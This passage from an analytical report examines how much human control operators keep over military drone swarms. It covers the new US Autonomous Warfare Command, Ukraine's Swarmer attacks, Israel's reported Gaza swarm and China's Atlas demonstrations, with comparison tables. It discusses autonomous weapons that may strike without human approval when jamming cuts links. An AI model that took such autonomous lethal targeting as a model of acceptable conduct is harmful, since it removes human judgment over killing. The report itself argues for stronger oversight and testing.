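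### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. It will be one of the military's top-level commands, led by a four-star officer, and will have some of the powers of a separate service such as the Navy. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants to establish the command by 1 October 2027. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing it under Owen West, a former energy trader and Marine, and Strasiser, the Navy SEAL who also spoke for the Orchestrator.

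The command is the latest step in a year of reorganisation. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Hegseth had put the Pentagon's uncrewed systems under a single manager in early July. A single organisation could give operators similar displays and stop procedures across all the services. At present, a soldier who switches to another manufacturer's drones may have to learn a new control system. CSIS complains that each maker supplies software only for its own drones. A common stop procedure would be especially valuable in a mixed swarm, where an order that halts the aircraft but leaves the boats running could be dangerous.

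The plans made public so far are mostly about speed. In October, West and Strasiser published a letter to the armed forces and industry that measures success by how fast a battlefield problem gets a solution the forces can use in quantity, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The letter adds that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", but Newsroom America's summary gives no measure of precision. One possible measure is how often units had to withdraw a solution because it failed.

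A one-page memo of 30 November set the next deadlines. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists them:

- by 4 December, send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on careers in robotics
- by 31 December, confer with Congress on the command's powers
- by 7 January 2027, nominate its commander.

West and Strasiser wrote that the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed systems quickly, adapt them and win "the cost exchange", which means destroying targets that cost the enemy more than the weapons cost the United States. None of the reported deadlines concerns testing or operator control, but the memo was only one page long, and the guidance to the armed forces may cover both.

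Training receives more attention. Hegseth said that every service would introduce new military occupations for autonomous warfare to keep experience in the force. The Army already has "robotics technicians". In *The real job of the Army's new 'robotics technicians' is constant adaptation* (Tucker, 2026), the head of Special Forces training argues that autonomy on the battlefield demands more than drone pilots and mechanics. This view is a welcome departure from the idea that any soldier can command a swarm in plain English without special training. Plain language makes it easier to give an order, but operators still have to learn when the swarm is likely to misidentify an object such as a tractor.

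Constant adaptation also makes training harder. Hegseth wants frontline troops and entrepreneurs to improve weapons together in fast cycles. If a unit updates its swarm's software every two weeks, testing each version with operators for three days would take 78 days a year, which few units can spare. Automated simulations, which the directive already encourages, could check most changes, and operators could test only the updates that alter the display, the choice of targets or the stop command. Without such a rule, an operator may press "encircle" and get a different manoeuvre from the one in last month's training.

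### How the programmes compare

The four questions that exposed the weak points of European research give a mixed result for the United States.

| | Studies or trains operators | Tests under jamming | Can stop the swarm | Reports publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFFSET | Measured commanders' workload | Met network failures, mostly by accident | Commanders could recall vehicles while links worked | Researchers published detailed papers |
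| Orchestrator | Aims to improve workload, responsiveness and understanding | Software must cope with intermittent links | No requirement in the announcement | Results promised at completion |
| Directive 3000.09 | Requires training and clear displays | Requires tests against realistic countermeasures | Requires clear deactivation procedures | No duty to publish reviews |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | New occupations and careers | No reported milestone | No reported milestone | Some plans public, one memo leaked |

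The American rules on testing and displays are more detailed than the European Defence Fund's exclusion of weapons without meaningful human control. But they are internal rules, which the Pentagon can rewrite, apply leniently or waive, so their value depends heavily on whether anyone outside the department can see how officials use them.

DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon said little about these reviews in the first year of the current directive. In June 2026, DefenseScoop found that it was still disclosing little about which weapons had gone through review. The Pentagon could publish the number of reviews, refusals and waivers each year without revealing any weapon's weaknesses.

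The Orchestrator results will be the next chance to learn how American operators perform. Figures on rejected targets, lost links and stop orders would be much more useful for judging control than a ranking of companies by speed.

Independent testers could collect the same figures for swarms that enter service. The Senate committee's draft would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

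## Operator control in Ukrainian, Israeli and Chinese swarm projects

The Pentagon is testing software that lets one person command many drones, and Ukrainian crews already use such software in combat. Israel reportedly used a swarm in Gaza in 2021. Chinese state television has shown swarms that it says a single person can control, including one with more than 200 drones. How much control the operator has in each case depends on who selects the targets, who approves the strike, how many people run the swarm and what the drones do when the link fails.

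### How Ukrainian crews attack with coordinated drones

In a common Ukrainian attack, a reconnaissance drone maps a route to a Russian trench, and two drones with small bombs follow it. A Ukrainian officer described this attack to the Wall Street Journal, and Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* quotes the newspaper's September 2025 report. The operator gives the drones a zone to search, and the two bombers determine between themselves which one releases its bombs and when. Ukrainian forces first used the drones' software, made by the Ukrainian company Swarmer, to lay mines in about autumn 2024.

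The usual attack uses three drones and a crew of three: an operator, a planner and a navigator. Other units have flown up to eight drones at once. If a crew of three ran all eight, there would be fewer than three drones per person, compared with about 35 on Northrop Grumman's team at Fort Campbell. The lower ratio saves only a modest amount of labour, but it is good for control, since pilots in the FleetScape experiment followed five drones well and lost much of their awareness at ten.

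Larger groups have flown only in tests. By September 2025 Swarmer had tested its software with 25 drones and was preparing a test with 100, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025). The software is designed for up to 690. At one point the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network. If every drone reports to every other, three drones produce six streams of messages, 25 produce 600 and 100 produce 9,900. Swarmer's founders said in Mind.ua's *Lords of the Swarm* that they could technically launch 100 drones, but that the main challenge was teaching the drones to communicate. Swarm drones also cost more than ordinary ones, which may limit how many Ukraine buys.

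In August 2026, Veselov (2026) wrote in the Ukrainian defence publication Militarnyi that combat use of swarms was still tactical and that neither Ukraine nor Russia had combined autonomy with large numbers of drones. Russia sends hundreds of Shahed attack drones at a time, but they generally follow assigned routes, and there is no public evidence that they redistribute targets after losses. Ukraine's strike on Russian airfields in June 2025 used 117 drones, which also did not act as a swarm, and its success depended on 18 months of human planning.

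Swarmer's own figures are much larger. The company counted 82,000 combat missions by October 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025), and more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to *NATO Drones* (2026), by Swarmer co-founder Alex Fink and Westlake. The software "supported" these missions, which need not mean that several coordinated drones attacked together. The officer's unit had used the software a little over a hundred times by September 2025, and about 800 units would have to use it that often to reach 82,000. The total therefore probably includes many simpler flights.

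Outside accounts differ on how common the coordinated attacks are. Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on the country's defence industry, found that some specialist publications described the technology as still in testing or cited isolated cases, while others described wider use. The officer's account is the best evidence for regular use because it comes from someone who flies the drones, though it covers only one unit.

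### Who approves a strike in Ukraine

Swarmer says a person makes the final decision to strike. Its chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, told Mind.ua that "a person should be responsible for key decisions", and SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* also reports the company's position that humans approve strikes. Fink and Westlake, whose account also comes from Swarmer, describe an operator who assesses the information from the drones, confirms the target and decides whether to engage.

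The officer's description is less clear. According to the Wall Street Journal, the operator gives the drones a target zone and "the command to engage when it is spotted". The operator may watch the reconnaissance drone's picture, recognise an occupied trench and then give the command. Or the operator may give the command together with the zone, before anyone has found the trench. In the second case, the software classifies what it detects as an enemy position or not, and the swarm is an autonomous weapon under the draft that states are negotiating at the United Nations.

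Swarmer's statements fit the first version, and so does its interface, which has a function for authorising the use of force. But an operator could use that function before or after the drones find the trench. To tell which version is true, an observer would need to see what the operator sees during an attack, or read the attack's log.

Even if the operator sees the trench before approving it as a target, one approval can cover many explosions because each bomber may carry up to 25 small bombs. If a soldier in the trench waves a white cloth after the first bomber has dropped its load, the operator needs a command that stops the second bomber within seconds. Swarmer does not specify in its public descriptions whether such a command exists or how fast it works.

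The software can also influence how much harm an approved strike does. Kupriienko told Defense One (2025) that the drones can exchange targets and choose the appropriate payload. If the target is a gun beside a farmhouse, the size of the bomb matters much more to the people nearby than which of two identical drones drops it. An operator who approves only the gun as a target leaves the choice of bomb, and so part of the risk to the farmhouse, to the software. The display could show the payload with the target, or the planner could forbid heavy bombs in certain zones.

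Defense One also reports that future operations may need only regular soldiers who can outline a mission, not trained pilots. This would help an army short of pilots. But pilots learn to tell an abandoned trench from an occupied one by watching hundreds of hours of aerial video. If Ukraine stops training pilots, it will have to find another way to teach that skill to swarm operators who have only drawn zones on a map.

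So far, crews have mostly used the system against targets that are comparatively easy to judge, such as known Russian trenches, which stay in place and have few civilians nearby. The officer's account is evidence that a small crew can control a few drones under those conditions, but it is much weaker evidence that one could control a swarm of 25 searching a town for vehicles.

### What jamming leaves to the machines

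Navigation was the first task Ukraine's drones took over from their operators, because jamming blocks satellite positioning as well as radio links. In the cargo system described in the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Multi-drone control* (2026), the operator marks an area on a map, and the software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly to the destination without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and flies each by hand only in the final minutes.

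One of the first units to use the system regularly, the Da Vinci Wolves battalion, doubled its deliveries within a month, according to the ministry. The ministry did not publish the number of deliveries or how many drones one operator handled. The manual part of each flight limits how many drones an operator can handle. If each drone needs three minutes of manual flying, the drones must arrive at least three minutes apart. If the wind brings two in together, one has to wait in the air, where Russian troops may see it.

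The ministry also calls the drones "invulnerable" to electronic warfare, which is an overstatement. The ministry itself says they rely on secure communications to navigate, and an operator needs a link to a drone to fly it manually. A jammer near the delivery point could interrupt the flight at its most delicate stage.

In this cargo system, software flies the long leg and a person controls the last part, where a mistake would be serious. Attack drones that guide themselves onto a target reverse this order because jamming is heaviest near the enemy. A person therefore makes the important decision earlier, using older information.

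Swarmer's drones can keep coordinating when a distant operator loses contact, because they communicate with one another over short distances. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports that the system is meant to carry out the operator's objective even with limited communication. If a person also approves every strike, the approval has to reach the drones before the link fails. It is unclear from public accounts whether a bomber would turn back, circle or attack if jamming began after the reconnaissance drone found a trench but before the operator responded. A company that promises human approval should be willing to answer this, and a buyer could test the answer in an afternoon with a jammer and a dummy trench.

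Fink and Westlake warn that people may have few chances to put faulty intelligence right after the drones have reached airspace the enemy contests and started to lose their links, and that autonomy can speed up the consequences. They want NATO to define how accurate, recent and well verified information must be before anyone launches autonomous drones based on it. Ukrainian forces have worked out such thresholds in practice, but many apply only to one unit, system or type of mission.

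The proposal would also suit Swarmer, which partners with Molfar Intelligence, a firm that collects and checks such information. The proposal is still good because it moves the check to a time when a person can make it. For example, a unit could accept a day-old picture of a trench but require a sighting less than ten minutes old for a truck. Such a rule can't help if the situation changes after the link fails, so it works best with a short time limit on the attack.

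### Israel's swarm in Gaza

Israel reportedly used a drone swarm in Gaza in 2021 to locate targets, and it is unclear whether any of the drones also carried explosives. In an overview, the Lowy Institute listed Israel among the countries with reported swarm research but judged that no state was yet capable of operational swarms. The label "swarm" therefore needs the same scrutiny here as in the Florida test.

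If the drones only located targets, human control depended on what the people who ordered and fired the weapons could see. They may have watched live video from the swarm or received only coordinates. Israel has not published a procedure that would show which.

What each person can see matters more than how many people are involved. Suppose a swarm operator, an intelligence officer and a gunner must all agree to a strike, and each independently catches half of all mistakes. One mistake in eight then gets through. But if only the operator sees the drones' images and the others see just coordinates, the others cannot check the operator's judgment, and half of the mistakes get through. In both cases, an army could truthfully report that three people approved every attack. Without knowing who saw what, nobody outside the Israeli military can judge how much control there was in Gaza, and the reported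 use of a swarm is not evidence of either good or poor control.

### China's televised demonstrations

On 20 January 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV disclosed details of a swarm test by the National University of Defence Technology (Asia Society, 2026). CCTV said one person could control more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched at the same time from several vehicles. According to Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report, the footage showed researchers watching the drones' status on a screen, and each drone could switch between reconnaissance, distraction and attack.

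Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the university, told CCTV that the drones form a swarm through "interconnection and autonomous negotiation". This resembles coordination by consensus, which is hard for an operator to follow. Xiang also said that in tests under electromagnetic interference, the drones could still plan their own flight paths and search an area. Searching without a link is much less dangerous than attacking without one, but it is unclear from Xiang's account whether a drone that finds something during such a search waits for an order.

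DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, called the test a milestone and said American systems had not publicly matched its scale. The lead is smaller than this suggests, since Northrop Grumman's team reported that one user controlled 174 air and ground vehicles in 2021. Researchers published detailed papers on that exercise. The Chinese broadcast gave the size of the swarm and showed pictures, but included no measure of how well the operator understood or directed it.

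Two months later, on 25 March, CCTV showed a complete demonstration of Atlas, a system made by the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC). Its launch vehicle, the Swarm-2, carries 48 drones, and one operator can control up to 96, according to CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026). Three targets that looked alike stood at a test range. The system identified one as the command vehicle, launched its drones and hit the vehicle.

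CCTV's footage shows a drone hitting a vehicle, but it is poor evidence that the software can tell command vehicles from others, because a system guessing at random would pick the right one of three targets a third of the time. Five correct choices in a row would be much more convincing, since the chance of guessing all five is 1 in 243. CCTV also did not show what would have happened if none of the three had been a command vehicle, which is the harder test for a weapon.

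It is unclear what the operator decided. Zhang Wei, an engineer, said "Our drone swarm has autonomously identified the command vehicle," then announced that "we will carry out an autonomous strike". A person could have checked the identification in the pause between the two steps, and "we" may mean that somebody gave the order. CCTV's list of shots mentions a "designated target" but not who designated it. The film lasts 79 seconds and may leave out an approval that took place.

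The launch vehicle releases one drone every three seconds, so launching 48 drones takes about two minutes and twenty seconds. The interval is meant to keep the drones safely apart, but an operator could also use it to hold back the rest if the first ones behave strangely. If two vehicles launched together, the operator would have 96 drones to watch in the same time.

The figure of one operator for 96 drones also leaves out the rest of the crew. Atlas includes a command vehicle and a support vehicle besides the launchers, and people have to drive the vehicles, load the drones and repair faults. CCTV did not give the size of the whole crew.

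In another state television video this year, CETC's engineers went further, saying that "even with zero signal" the drones can complete the mission together, and that they operate "entirely on their own without human controls" (quoted in Hosford, 2026, *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion*). The engineers may mean that the drones choose their own targets, or only that they can finish attacks on targets a person has picked, as some Ukrainian drones do.

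Hosford thinks claims of similar advances from China's civilian industry make CETC's claims somewhat more credible. They add only a little credibility, since companies that hope to sell drones all have a reason to make them. In September, CETC's research institute wrote that "looking impressive is not the same as being combat-effective", according to Liang (2026), *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, in the state-run Global Times. The institute proposed judging swarms by five capabilities, including survivability, situational awareness, and planning and decision-making. These are sensible tests, but a swarm could pass them while its operator understood very little of what it was doing.

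Other Chinese research may make the operator's task harder. The Wall Street Journal reported in January on Chinese military work that models swarms of drones and robots on animal behaviour, as noted in CSET's *China Trains AI-Controlled Weapons With Learning From Hawks, Coyotes* (2026). If rules based on animal behaviour produce emergent behaviour in a swarm, engineers need to test with people at the controls whether an operator can predict and stop it. Neither CCTV broadcast included results from such tests.

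### What Chinese officials promise

Two weeks before CCTV showed the "autonomous strike", China's defence ministry said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. "Human primacy must be upheld," its spokesperson Jiang Bin said on 11 March, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Jiang objected to giving algorithms the power to determine life and death. Tencent News carried a longer version of the remarks, in which Jiang warned that the world of the film *The Terminator* could one day come true.

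Jiang was answering a question about the American military's use of AI, so his statement was partly a criticism of a rival, but it is still a public commitment. Chinese diplomats have repeated its substance. At an international summit on military AI, Li Chijiang, the head of the Chinese delegation, said that relevant weapon systems must always remain under human control. But China declined to join the summit's declaration, as did the United States, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

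The Atlas demonstration can be consistent with the ministry's promise because "relevant" and "human control" are undefined. Atlas would be under human control if an officer had to approve the command vehicle as a target, but also, in a much weaker sense, if an officer only pressed the launch button. A real command vehicle has people inside, so software that selects and attacks one without approval would do what Jiang objected to.

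Chinese officers may have less freedom to approve strikes than the demonstrations suggest. Writers in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, argued in November that drone warfare is too fast for China's chain of command and pointed to Delta, Ukraine's battlefield information system. American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let officers decide for themselves, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026).

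If those analysts are right, the person supervising 200 drones may not be the person who can approve an attack. If the swarm finds 30 targets and a superior needs two minutes to decide on each, the last decision comes after an hour, when many of the drones will have run out of power. The superior also depends on the information the operator passes on. Commanders could avoid the delay by approving categories of target before launch. They would keep their authority, but nobody would judge each individual target. It is not publicly known whether the Chinese military does this.

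### Combat use beside demonstrations

| | Who selects the targets | Who approves the strike | People and drones | When the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, attacks with Swarmer | The operator sets a zone; unclear who recognises the position | A person, according to Swarmer | Crew of three, usually with three drones | The drones keep coordinating; unclear whether they attack without approval |
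| Israel, Gaza 2021 | The swarm located targets | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| China, university test | Unclear | Unclear | One person for more than 200 drones, according to state media | The drones keep searching, according to a researcher |
| China, Atlas | The software, according to state media | Unclear | One operator for up to 96 drones, according to state media | The drones complete the mission, according to the maker's engineers |

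The drone groups Ukraine is known to use in combat are far smaller than those shown on Chinese television. Price and overloaded networks explain part of the difference, so it does not prove that people cannot supervise more drones. But the Ukrainian numbers are probably more realistic, because soldiers chose them for flying through jamming rather than for a broadcast.

Combat use is less well documented than controlled studies. Ukrainian crews regularly make the decisions about killing that the OFFSET exercise left out, but nobody has published how often they rejected a proposed target or noticed an error too late. The public has only a mission count from the company that sells the software.

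Ukraine has good reasons to keep the details secret while Russia is looking for weaknesses, but it could share totals with allies or publish them after the war. If only a tenth of Swarmer's 100,000 missions were coordinated attacks with one proposed target each, and operators rejected one proposal in 50, the logs would contain about 200 rejections made under real conditions. Researchers could examine what the operators had seen in those cases and compare them with the strikes that someone should have rejected.
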